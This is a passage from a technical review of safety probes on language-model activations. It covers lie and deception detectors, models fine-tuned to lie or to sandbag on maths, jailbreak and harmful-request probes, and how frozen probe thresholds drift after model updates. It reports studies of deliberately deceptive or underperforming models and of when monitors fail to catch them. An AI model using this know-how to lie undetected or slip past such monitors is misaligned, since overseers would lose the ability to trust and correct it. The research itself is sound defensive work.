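| Gemma 3 12B | 9 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.59 |

The judge's correlation partly reflects which models write out their reasoning. The judge did little better than guessing on Llama 3.3 70B and the Gemma 3 models, which are near the bottom of the index and normally answer without separate reasoning text. It reached 0.85 on Qwen3-4B, which scores no higher on the index but does write out its reasoning.

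For the other detectors, a higher balanced accuracy could mean that the scores separate lies from honest answers better. It could also mean that the 1% threshold suits the test data better in some models, because their honest trivia answers score more like their Alpaca responses. The results for individual models don't include AUROC, which would help distinguish these explanations.

A new threshold can't fix a probe that ranks responses badly, and ranking quality also varies between models. When Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.689 over ten deception datasets, with 0.984 on one and 0.374 on another. They trained 2,000 probes with different settings and found that the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 71.0% in Llama 3.3 70B.

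The best training data also seems to depend on the model. Cooney and colleagues tried a more varied set of instructions from Natarajan and colleagues. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 in Qwen3.6-27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 in Qwen3.5-27B, although the two models are closely related and each had its own threshold.

### Models trained to lie

Instructing a model to lie is a convenient way to produce examples, but a model that has learned to lie during training is more worrying. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B to create 13 such models. One type assumes that the user is a woman and adapts its answers accordingly, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Another deliberately makes mistakes on mathematics questions in English.

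A model that makes a false statement is lying only if it believes something else. The researchers kept only responses where the written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also tested two of the three groups of models on new tasks that depended on the belief without mentioning it. Among the models trained to assume a gender, Qwen3.5 did so in 60% of cases and Qwen3.6 in 78%. Those trained to fail at mathematics reasoned about failing on 94% of new questions. This is reasonable evidence that many of the responses were lies, though some labels may still be wrong.

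The reasoning judge had a median balanced accuracy of 0.82 on these models, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers selected responses whose reasoning revealed the belief. The other detectors fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. Cooney and colleagues retrained and recalibrated them for every fine-tuned model, so thresholds left unchanged after a model update don't explain these drops.

### Misplaced threshold or missing signal

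A balanced accuracy near 0.5 can come from a detector that ranks lies well but has its threshold in the wrong place. AUROC can separate this from a failure of the ranking itself. If the scores of lies and honest responses are normal with equal standard deviations, the best threshold for balanced accuracy is halfway between their means, and it gives

highest balanced accuracy = Φ( Φ⁻¹(AUROC) / √2 ),

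where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal probability Φ. The last column of the table applies this formula to the median AUROC on the trained liars.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained | Highest balanced accuracy, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
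| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

On this estimate, a better threshold could recover about half of the Apollo probe's drop (16 of 33 points), about a quarter of the drop for Unrelated Questions (9 of 35), and about a fifth for the Did-You-Lie probe (3 of 16). Most of the drop for the last two detectors therefore comes from worse ranking.

The estimate is rough, because it combines medians from several models and real scores aren't exactly normal. On prompted lies, the Apollo and Did-You-Lie probes did about two points better than the formula allows. The prompted figures for the three detectors (0.85, 0.81 and 0.85) are also uncertain. Cooney and colleagues present them as results for the same base models, but their separate results for those two models average about 0.90, 0.91 and 0.78.

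The Apollo probe's threshold may have met its 1% false-positive target. If scores are normally distributed, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 catches only 8.5% of lies when its threshold flags exactly 1% of honest responses, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.54. The observed balanced accuracy of 0.52 could therefore come from a correctly calibrated threshold that is too strict for such a weak detector, or from a threshold that flags nearly everything. These cases need different remedies, so a study should report the false-positive rate on the test data as well as AUROC.

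A probe may have a low AUROC because it uses the wrong direction, even if the activations contain the information. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on part of each of their ten datasets and reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of them, compared with an average of 0.689 for the probe trained on simple facts.

To test whether fine-tuning caused the probes' poor performance, Cooney and colleagues also gave an ordinary Qwen3.5-27B the instructions about the user's gender in a prompt. The Did-You-Lie probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its later drop. The Apollo probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.68 even on the prompted model, so it apparently can't detect this kind of lie well, whether the lie comes from a prompt or from training.

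Some probes usually score honest responses higher than deceptive ones, and no threshold can fix this. *Cross Dataset Transfer Evaluation of Deception Probes* trained probes in five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on Apollo Research's role-play data and tested them on the sandbagging data, where all five had an AUROC between 0.157 and 0.273. Reversing the sign of the scores would raise AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.84, but a researcher would need labelled sandbagging examples to know that the sign was wrong. The small models were also processing text that the 70-billion-parameter model had written, so this isn't a direct test of how they represent their own lies.

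### Calibrating on the wrong negatives

Ordinary chat responses are easy to collect, but they differ from lies in many ways besides honesty. In the tests of the trained liars, the honest responses resembled the lies much more closely. For example, a model that falsely denied knowing the user's gender might truthfully deny knowing the user's age. A threshold that 1% of recipes and summaries exceed could have a very different false-positive rate on truthful denials.

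Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured a difference of this kind for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to elicit content a model would normally refuse to produce. They set thresholds separately for each of four models to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in a curated set of instructions. A linear probe then flagged 12% to 20% of harmless prompts from real users. Because the curated sample had only 200 prompts, chance alone could have raised the rate to about 9%, but this is still below the rates found in most cases.

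For another detector, the researchers tested whether the small sample was the problem by calibrating on equally small samples of real prompts. The false-positive rate was lower than with the curated prompts, so the type of prompt mattered more than the number.

Recalibrating on real prompts lowered the probe's false-positive rate to 5% or less, but also lowered its average detection rate from 77–95% to 40–71%. The earlier detection rates were higher because the probe was flagging far more harmless prompts than intended.

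A small change in the threshold can also sharply change how many attacks a detector catches. For one type of attack on Llama 2, a detector with an AUROC of 0.94 caught 11% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. Tehabsim and colleagues call this an operating-point failure rather than a ranking failure. A linear probe on Llama 3 had an AUROC of only 0.59 for the same type of attack, which a small change in the threshold wouldn't fix.

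Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, used harmless prompts that were much harder to tell from harmful ones. For each of five models, Schwarz built a probe whose direction was the average activation for 100 harmful requests minus the average for 100 harmless ones. Each model's threshold was the 5th percentile of scores for another 100 harmful requests, so it should catch about 95% of such requests. This fixes the true-positive rate instead of the false-positive rate.

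Schwarz then applied each model's threshold, unchanged, to two sets of new prompts. The first, XSTest, contains 250 harmless prompts meant to be difficult for safety filters. The second contains 70 pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one harmless request on the same topic and in similar wording. For instance, a request to analyse a malicious program during an authorised investigation uses much of the same vocabulary as a request to prepare it for an attack.

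Balanced error in the table is 1 minus balanced accuracy on the pairs. For the last column, Schwarz chose a new threshold on some of the pairs and tested it on the others, without changing the probe.

| Model | Threshold | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged | Harmless paired prompts flagged | Balanced error, original threshold | Balanced error, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.9 | 0% | 98.6% | 49% | 33% |
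| Mistral 7B | 66.4 | 1.2% | 98.6% | 50% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.7 | 0% | 81.4% | 44% | 23% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 40.7 | 0.4% | 97.1% | 49% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 10.5 | 0% | 68.6% | 37% | 23% |

The thresholds range from 8.9 to 66.4, so no single value would have worked for all five models. Even with a separate threshold for each model, the probes flagged most of the harmless requests in the paired prompts, along with 94% to 100% of the harmful ones.

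Calibrating on XSTest would not have helped. For four of the models, the original threshold flags less than 1% of XSTest prompts, so a threshold set to flag 1% would be no higher and would flag at least as many of the harmless paired prompts. A researcher using only XSTest would have reported a false-positive rate of about 1% for a detector that blocks most legitimate requests on sensitive topics.

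These results directly separate the threshold's contribution to the error from the ranking's. New thresholds reduced the balanced error by 14 to 21 percentage points, but an error of 23% to 33% remained. The ranking had also worsened, with AUROC falling from at least 0.996 on the original kind of data to between 0.70 and 0.86 on the pairs.

The harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs, but a single threshold still works badly because the topic also affects the score. For example, if the harmful and harmless requests score 12 and 10 in one pair and 8 and 6 in another, any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request at 8 also flags the harmless one at 10.

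When Schwarz trained other types of classifier on the same data and set thresholds by the same rule, their main error was missing harmful requests. They caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful paired requests, while flagging at most 21% of the harmless ones. Classifiers trained on the pairs did much better, with balanced errors of 4% to 11% in the three models tested. The activations therefore contained the distinction, but training on broad data hadn't taught the probes to use it. Much of the distinction was also present in the text, since a word-frequency classifier trained on the pairs had a balanced error of 12%.

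### Carrying a probe to another family

All these thresholds are for probes trained separately on each model. Reusing one model's probe on another would save work, but models differ in width, and dimension 500 in one model has no particular relation to dimension 500 in another. *Cross Dataset Transfer Evaluation of Deception Probes* tested a restricted set of the original probe's coordinates on its five smaller models, and AUROC averaged between 0.453 and 0.489, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

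Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, avoids the problem by describing each activation through its similarity to a fixed set of reference points:

1. Give every model the same 48 neutral prompts, called anchors, and record the activations about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. For each new response, compute the cosine similarity between its activation and each of the 48 anchor activations. This gives 48 numbers, however wide the model is.
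3. Standardise each number within each model by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
4. Train a logistic regression on the numbers from one model and apply it to those from another.

Cosine similarities don't change if a model's activations all rotate together or grow by the same factor, so using them removes two of the arbitrary differences between models. Standardising the similarities removes differences in their average and spread.

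Nyoma had three models from different families (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B) answer honestly and lie on instruction about 24 facts. Probes trained on one model and tested on another had a mean AUROC of 0.933 across the six pairings, with a range of 0.87 to 0.98. In a harder test, probes learned from lies told in a role-play and had to detect lies told in a bluffing game, or the reverse. Their mean AUROC was 0.821 when they were also tested on a model from a different family.

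The prompts that asked for lies were longer than those that asked for honest answers, so the probe might have been detecting length. Nyoma added filler to the honest prompts until the lengths matched. AUROC for transfer between Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2 stayed at 0.87 to 0.90. Transfers involving Phi-3 collapsed or reversed, with AUROC from Qwen2.5 to Phi-3 falling from 0.96 to nearly 0. The filler changed Phi-3's activations unusually strongly, so Nyoma couldn't tell whether the original result depended on length or the filler caused the reversal. This leaves good evidence of transfer for only one pair of families, Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2.

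Nyoma reports only AUROC and doesn't apply a threshold from one model to another. Standardising the scores would remove the difference between models A and B in the example at the start, where every score in model B was 0.5 plus 1.3 times a score in model A. But it may not make a threshold transferable in general, because the mean and standard deviation depend on how many of the responses are lies.

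Suppose honest answers have a mean score of 0, lies have a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. If half the answers are lies, as in Nyoma's data, the overall mean is 1. A threshold at the mean then flags 84% of lies and 16% of honest answers. If a new model almost never lies, its overall mean is close to 0, and a threshold at that mean flags about half of its honest answers.

A researcher would therefore still need honest answers from the new model to set its threshold. Twenty-four are too few for a 1% false-positive rate, because a single false positive among them is a rate of about 4%. If the scores for lies and honest answers were normally distributed with equal spreads, a detector with an AUROC of 0.933 would catch only about 42% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate, even with a perfectly placed threshold.

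## Safety probes kept unchanged when the model is updated

When a developer updates a model, keeping the old safety probe is easier than fitting a new one, which requires collecting labelled examples and recording activations again for every release. The two versions usually have the same width and depth, so the old probe still gives every prompt a score, and nothing visibly breaks. If the developer also keeps the old threshold, it is called a frozen threshold.

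### Ranking after quantisation and fine-tuning

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested old linear probes after 12 kinds of update to Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probes were trained to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and unsafe requests among safe ones that resemble them. Duan trained them at six layers on five random subsets of the training data, and tested 2,520 combinations of model, task, update, layer and subset.

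Some of the updates were forms of quantisation, which is meant to leave a model's behaviour unchanged. The others used LoRA, a lightweight kind of fine-tuning that trains two small matrices for each large weight matrix and adds their product to it. QLoRA does the same with a quantised model.

| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
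| 8-bit or 4-bit quantisation | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantisation (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept as separate matrices | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The last two columns are Duan's criteria for a stale probe, which apply only to probes that started with an AUROC of at least 0.75. Results also varied by task. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 57% of combinations for personal information but only 8% for unsafe requests. This may be partly because two of the seven fine-tuning updates trained the model to remove personal information from text.

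### Mapping new activations onto old ones

Duan repaired the stale probes without any new labels. The method, called realignment, works as follows:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, and record both sets of activations at the probe's layer.
2. Fit a matrix A that brings each new activation as close as possible to the old activation for the same prompt.
3. Multiply the activation for any later prompt by A, and give the result to the old probe.

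For a new activation h′, the probe then computes w·(Ah′) + b instead of w·h′ + b. Suppose a prompt's activation was (2, 1) in the old model and is (1, 2) in the new one, because the update swapped the two dimensions. A probe that reads only the first dimension now gets 1 instead of 2. A matrix that swaps the dimensions back restores the old score.

Duan tried this on 216 combinations, and it repaired all 111 that needed repair. The standard for success was lenient, requiring recovery of only half the lost AUROC, but recovery was often nearly complete. For personal information, AUROC had fallen by 0.13 to 0.15, and realignment restored it to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Fitting the matrix to mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes much worse. In a separate test, probes retrained on the new activations recovered a median of 98% of the loss, so the fine-tuned models still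 encoded the information, but in a different direction.

### A 1% threshold before and after 16 updates

An update that preserves the ranking can still change how many prompts reach a frozen threshold. Shire and Kim (2026) measured this in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts and chose the layer using only the old model. They set the threshold at the lowest score that at most 1% of a separate set of benign prompts reached. They then swapped in the new model, kept the probe and threshold unchanged, and measured the false-positive rate on other benign prompts. They repeated this with 1,000 different splits of the benign prompts into threshold-setting and test sets, to average out the effect of any one split.

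The study covered 16 updates, two of them on two datasets, and the table lists all 18 resulting cases. The phase 1 prompts came from the Aegis 2.0 dataset except where marked, and the phase 2 prompts all came from WildGuardMix. SFT is supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and DPO is a later stage that trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Phase | Update | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | Harmful prompts flagged, old → new | Change in AUROC |
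|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mistral-7B v0.1 → Instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | −0.006 |
| 1 | The same, on WildGuardMix | 9.5 | 71.3% → 89.4% | −0.004 |
| 1 | Gemma-2-9B → Instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | +0.001 |
| 1 | Llama-3-8B → Instruct | 2.4 | 42.0% → 54.1% | +0.005 |
| 1 | The same, on WildGuardMix | 2.1 | 69.6% → 79.8% | +0.005 |
| 1 | Llama-3.1-8B → Instruct | 2.2 | 41.1% → 53.5% | +0.004 |
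| 1 | Qwen2.5-7B → Instruct | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | +0.004 |
| 1 | OLMo-2-7B → Instruct | 3.1 | 38.0% → 57.0% | +0.004 |
| 1 | Llama-3-8B → Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.000 |
| 2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 → v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | −0.004 |
| 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct → Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.3 | 77.3% → 83.9% | −0.001 |
| 2 | Qwen2-7B-Instruct → Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.03 | 74.3% → 69.7% | −0.004 |
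| 2 | Phi-3-mini → Phi-3.5-mini | 1.17 | 73.2% → 74.1% | −0.001 |
| 2 | OLMo-2-7B → SFT | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | +0.003 |
| 2 | OLMo-2-7B SFT → DPO | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.000 |
| 2 | OLMo-2-7B DPO → Instruct | 1.06 | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.000 |
| 2 | Tulu-3-8B SFT → DPO | 0.78 | 82.5% → 77.8% | −0.001 |
| 2 | Tulu-3-8B DPO → final | 0.91 | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.000 |

The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by more than half in one. Four of the ten increases are borderline, because the range across the 1,000 splits includes a ratio of 2. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so none of the 18 probes is stale by Duan's criteria.

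The largest increase in the false-positive rate, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came from turning the base model Mistral-7B v0.1 into an instruction-following model. (The table gives a 17.4-fold increase because it averages the ratio over the splits.) The probe also detected twice as many harmful prompts, but it was no better at telling them apart from benign ones. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, these rates are consistent with benign scores rising by 1.3 standard deviations and harmful scores by 1.1.

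The update from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 had the opposite effect. The false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its old value, and the probe caught only 36.5% of harmful prompts instead of 73.8%. By the same rough calculation, both sets of scores fell by about one standard deviation. This failure is harder to notice because users complain about wrongly blocked requests but not about harmful ones that get through.

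*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found a similar contrast with a threshold that wasn't set for any particular false-positive rate. The study applied probes from four base models to the reasoning models that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning those base models on a stronger model's output. On a set of toxic prompts and benign ones that sound harmful, AUROC changed by −0.015 to +0.042, but the probes flagged 38–68% of the benign prompts, up from 29–42%.

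AUROC fell much less for Shire and Kim than for Duan, a difference that Shire and Kim call unexplained. When they fine-tuned a model with LoRA themselves, the median change was about −0.009, compared with −0.037 for Duan. The probes differed in ways that could matter. Duan fitted each one to fewer than 600 examples and read only the last token, at six fixed layers, while Shire and Kim used 3,200 examples, averaged over tokens and picked the best layer.

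### Updates that stayed on target

A frozen threshold can still work after an update. In four of the phase 2 cases, the false-positive rate rose by 17% or less, and in two more it fell by 22% or less. These six cases include all the later training stages of OLMo-2 and Tulu-3, which start from a model that has already learned to follow instructions. According to Shire and Kim, an anonymous paper from October 2026 also found that such updates move a threshold less than updates to a base model do.

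A probe that keeps its target false-positive rate at one threshold and on one kind of prompt may not keep it at other thresholds or on other prompts. After the Qwen update, the false-positive rate at a threshold set for 5% rather than 1% was 30% lower than before. The Phi update barely changed the false-positive rate on WildGuardMix, but the probe flagged 2.2 times as many harmless XSTest prompts as before.

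The layer and token position also matter. In a test outside the 18 cases, an update from the base model Mistral-7B v0.1 to v0.2 gave a ratio of 1.01 at the chosen layer but 2.89 at another. When Shire and Kim read only the last token of the prompt, the ratio fell from 1.03 to 0.24 for Qwen and from 2.3 to 0.5 for the Llama-3-8B-Instruct update. They also reselected the layer and probe settings for this test, so the token position may not be the only cause.

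### Why the two phases can't be compared directly

The false-positive rate at least doubled or halved in eight of the nine phase 1 cases but only three of the nine in phase 2. Any of several other differences between the phases could have produced this gap, so it doesn't establish that turning a base model into an instruction-following one is riskier than updating a model that already follows instructions. In phase 1, both models received the raw text, which is an unusual input for an instruction-tuned model. In phase 2, instruction-tuned models received prompts in their usual chat format, and the probe averaged over the user's words only. The datasets also differed, and Shire and Kim fixed a rule for choosing the updates in phase 2 but not in phase 1.

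Even within phase 2, three updates changed the text surrounding the prompt as well as the weights. For example, the OLMo-2 base model received raw text, while its SFT successor received text in the chat format. That update and the one from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which also changed the surrounding text, were the only two in phase 2 where the false-positive rate more than doubled.

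A more controlled experiment compared kinds of fine-tuning on a single base model, Mistral-7B v0.1, using the same input format. After 25 training steps on general instructions, the false-positive rate was off its target by a factor of 1.6 on average across layers. After 25 steps on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, it was off by a factor of about 10. After 100 steps, the factors were 1.4 and 4.6. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves benign prompts slightly towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful. This experiment is the study's best evidence that the kind of update matters, although it used only one training run per dataset. The error was largest after the fewest steps, which suggests that developers can't assume a short fine-tune is harmless.

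### The mean and spread of benign scores

The false-positive rate depends only on the scores of benign prompts, so Shire and Kim asked how much of its change they could explain with two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation of those scores. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be the mean and standard deviation before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ the same quantities after it. Their two-moment model takes each old score s and replaces it with

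s̃ = μ₁ + (s − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀.

The model's predicted false-positive rate is the share of these adjusted scores that reach the frozen threshold. The adjustment keeps the shape of the old distribution, so it doesn't assume that scores are normally distributed. The example at the start used the same kind of adjustment to turn model A into model B.

Before any phase 2 test scores existed, Shire and Kim recorded a prediction that the two-moment model would estimate the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in at least 80% of 63 combinations of update and layer. It did so in 90.5%. But predicting no change every time would have been right in 65%, because the rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5 in 41 of the combinations. In the 22 with larger changes, the two-moment model was right in 17.

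Using only the shift in the mean was right in 9 of those 22. In phase 1, where many more rates changed, it was right in 27% of the combinations with a change, compared with 86% for the full model. The spread matters this much because a 1% threshold lies far from the mean. If the standard deviation of normally distributed scores grows by 20% while their mean stays the same, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 2.6%.

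The model predicts the false-positive rate on a set of prompts from those same prompts' new scores, so it accounts for a change only after the fact. To make a practical test, Shire and Kim applied the same idea to different prompts.

### Checking a threshold without new labels

A developer who kept the benign prompts that originally set the threshold can run them through the new model. The estimated-rate check takes the mean and standard deviation of their scores before and after the update, and assumes that both distributions are normal. If T is the frozen threshold, the estimated change in the false-positive rate is

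G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)].

The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. For models A and B, G is 8% divided by 1%, which is 8, so the check raises an alarm.

Shire and Kim compared this with other checks on 156 combinations of update and layer from phase 1. They counted a combination as damaged if the false-positive rate on separate benign prompts had at least doubled or halved.

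| Check | Damaged combinations that raised an alarm | Undamaged combinations that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Duan's AUROC criteria | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated-rate check | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Counting stored benign prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for any change in the benign scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The last check flags almost half of the harmless updates because it reacts to changes anywhere in the distribution, including far below the threshold.

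Simple counting works about as well as the estimated-rate check, without assuming a shape for the distribution. But the count is noisy because only about 10 of 1,000 stored prompts reach a 1% threshold, whereas the mean and standard deviation use all 1,000. With only 200 stored prompts, the estimated-rate check separated damaged from undamaged combinations better than counting did. It still misses some damage, including about two-thirds of the few damaged layers in the Qwen2.5-7B update.

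Measuring how far the activations have moved is a poor substitute for testing the probe. Between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity measure CKA stayed at or above 0.993 at every layer, but the false-positive rate more than tripled. Tsatsos found the reverse in the distilled models, where the direction separating unsafe from safe prompts turned by 30° to 35° but AUROC hardly changed. A probe's score changes only when activations move along its weight vector, and overall measures of change mostly reflect movement in other directions.

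### Re-setting the threshold

If the false-positive rate has changed, the developer can set a new threshold using the new model's scores on the same stored prompts. The probe stays the same, and the whole procedure takes one run of 1,000 prompts through the new model. In the nine phase 1 cases, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

That average was almost guaranteed, because the stored prompts and the test prompts came from the same source. If the calibration prompts don't resemble real use, the new threshold can be as misleading as those in the lie-detection studies. Re-setting the threshold also can't improve how well the probe ranks prompts. For Mistral-7B v0.1, the probe detected 39.6% of harmful prompts with the old model, 79.1% after the update with the frozen threshold, and 35.1% with the new threshold. The fair comparison is between the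 first and last figures, and by that measure the update made the probe slightly worse.

Shire and Kim also tested two repairs that don't need prompts known to be benign. One measures the share of ordinary traffic that scored above the threshold with the old model, then sets the new model's threshold so that the same share scores above it. This worked well when 1% of the traffic was harmful with both models. When the harmful share rose to 5%, the extra harmful prompts scored highest and pushed the threshold up, so the false-positive rate fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times its target.

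The other repair updates the averages that the probe subtracts from each activation before scoring it. Those averages came from training data that was half harmful. Recomputing them from traffic that is 99% benign moves the zero point towards the benign prompts, which raises their scores relative to the threshold. The false-positive rate was 5 to 24 times its target, worse than doing nothing in eight of the nine cases.

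### Why realignment can miss the target rate

Realignment repaired AUROC in Duan's tests, but Shire and Kim found that a realigned probe can still need a new threshold. They fitted the matrix in two ways. Ridge regression minimises the squared error between mapped and old activations, plus a penalty on large entries in the matrix. The Procrustes method allows only rotations and reflections. AUROC stayed above Duan's limits with both methods, as it had without any repair. But the false-positive rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with ridge regression (nine from each phase and nine from Shire and Kim's own fine-tuned models), and in 13 of the 27 with Procrustes.

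A matrix that fits well on average can still change the few scores that determine the false-positive rate. Suppose it multiplies every score by 0.8. The prompts stay in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. But a prompt now reaches a threshold of 2.326 only if its old score was at least 2.91. If the old scores follow a standard normal distribution, the false-positive rate drops from 1% to 0.18%. Ridge regression tends to cause such shrinkage because its penalty pushes the matrix's entries toward zero.

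The evidence suggests that shrinkage is only part of the explanation. Shire and Kim's predictions of how much each method would change the spread of the scores were wrong. After Procrustes, the two-moment model explained the remaining error in every case, so that error was a shift in the mean or spread. After ridge regression, it explained only 56% of cases in phase 1 and 63% in phase 2, so the mapping had also changed the shape of the distribution. With either method, a developer who realigns a probe still has to measure its false-positive rate and may need to reset the threshold.

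### How many benign prompts a 1% threshold needs

A threshold meant to flag 1% of benign prompts will rarely flag exactly 1% of new ones, because the prompts that set it are only a sample. If each of n independent prompts has a probability p of reaching a given threshold, the share that do so has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For p = 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.31 percentage points with 1,000 prompts and 0.14 with 5,000, the numbers Shire and Kim used in their two phases. The range within two standard deviations is about 0.4% to 1.6% with 1,000 prompts, and 0.7% to 1.3% with 5,000. A threshold set on 1,000 prompts could therefore easily have a true false-positive rate one and a half times its target before any update.

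Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, turns this into a planning rule. Suppose we want two standard deviations to be at most a fraction r of the target. When p is small, 1 − p is close to 1, so we need 2√(p/n) = rp, which gives

n = 4/(r²p).

A 1% false-positive target needs 1,600 benign prompts for a precision of ±50%, 6,400 for ±25% and 40,000 for ±10%. A 0.1% target needs ten times as many in each case.

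Setting a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate takes at least 99 prompts, with the threshold at the highest score. A permutation test needs 99 shuffles to reach a p-value of 0.01 for the same reason. With 99 prompts, the false-positive rate averages 1% across samples, but it varies widely and has about a 14% chance (0.98⁹⁹) of exceeding 2%.

Sampling error also affects comparisons between models. If each of two models has its threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate on its own 1,000 prompts, the difference between their true false-positive rates has a standard deviation of about 0.44 percentage points.

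Berlin, who works on AI security at Cisco, proposes giving users a score whose meaning stays fixed. For every release, the developer uses that model's scores on benign inputs to convert raw scores to a common scale, on which a cut-off of 0.3 always means a false-positive rate of 1% and 0.5 means 0.1%. Users can then keep a cut-off of 0.3 while the raw threshold behind it changes. In a test on credit-card fraud, a conversion fitted to 59,706 legitimate transactions gave a false-positive rate of 1.02% on new transactions, against a target of 1%. This shows that the conversion is accurate for the single detector tested, but not whether the scale stays consistent between releases.

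### The thresholds of Google's Gemini probes

A developer doesn't have to aim for a fixed false-positive rate. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in Gemini 2.5 Flash, work that informed the probes Google later deployed. They chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of its errors on validation data. False positives on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50 and missed attacks a weight of 5. (False positives on harmless cybersecurity questions had a weight of 2, but the validation data contained none of these, so they affected only the final evaluation.) The rule therefore minimises

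50 × false-positive rate + 5 × (1 − true-positive rate).

Lowering the threshold is worthwhile only as long as each extra percentage point of false positives brings at least ten extra points of detection.

Because this trade-off differs between probes, false-positive rates on ordinary short prompts ranged from 0.1% to 1.9% across the designs that Kramár and colleagues compared. The design they selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions, and missed 8.6% of short attacks. The validation prompts were all short, and some designs performed badly on longer ones. One design, which scores a prompt by its highest-scoring tokens, flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts but 82% of very long ones, presumably because a longer prompt has more chances of containing high-scoring tokens.

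A rule that weighs missed attacks against false positives suits a developer who has to decide what to block, but it makes versions of a model harder to compare. Reapplying the rule after an update could change the false-positive rate as well as the threshold, so a change in the number of flagged prompts wouldn't show whether users had started sending more attacks. The rule also needs labelled attacks each time, whereas a threshold based on the false-positive rate needs only benign prompts.

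## Comparing probes across model sizes and families

Researchers also fit a separate probe to each of several models and compare the results, often to see whether an ability grows with model size. AUROC suits such comparisons because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. But it depends on the number of training labels, the layer and the kind of text, and any of these can create or hide a trend with model size.

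### Probe error and model size

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) measured probe error (1 − AUROC) in 20 base models from five families. They tested six tasks: judging whether a statement is true, and detecting sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim), policy violations, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injection (an instruction inside data that the model reads). They trained each probe with ten training set sizes, from 32 to a million labels.

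The comparison required new datasets because the public ones were too easy. A classifier that only counts words and word pairs had an AUROC of at least 0.70 on all 14 public safety datasets where it could be run. On seven of the 14, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.90 with just 32 labels. In the new datasets, examples come in pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "Marine Corps".

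Their main probe, called CC++, reads every layer at every token. On the truth task with a million labels, its error fell from 0.18 in Qwen2.5-0.5B to 0.056 in Qwen2.5-72B. For a model with N billion parameters, they fitted

E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22).

Each doubling of size therefore multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86. All seven models were within 0.012 of this curve.

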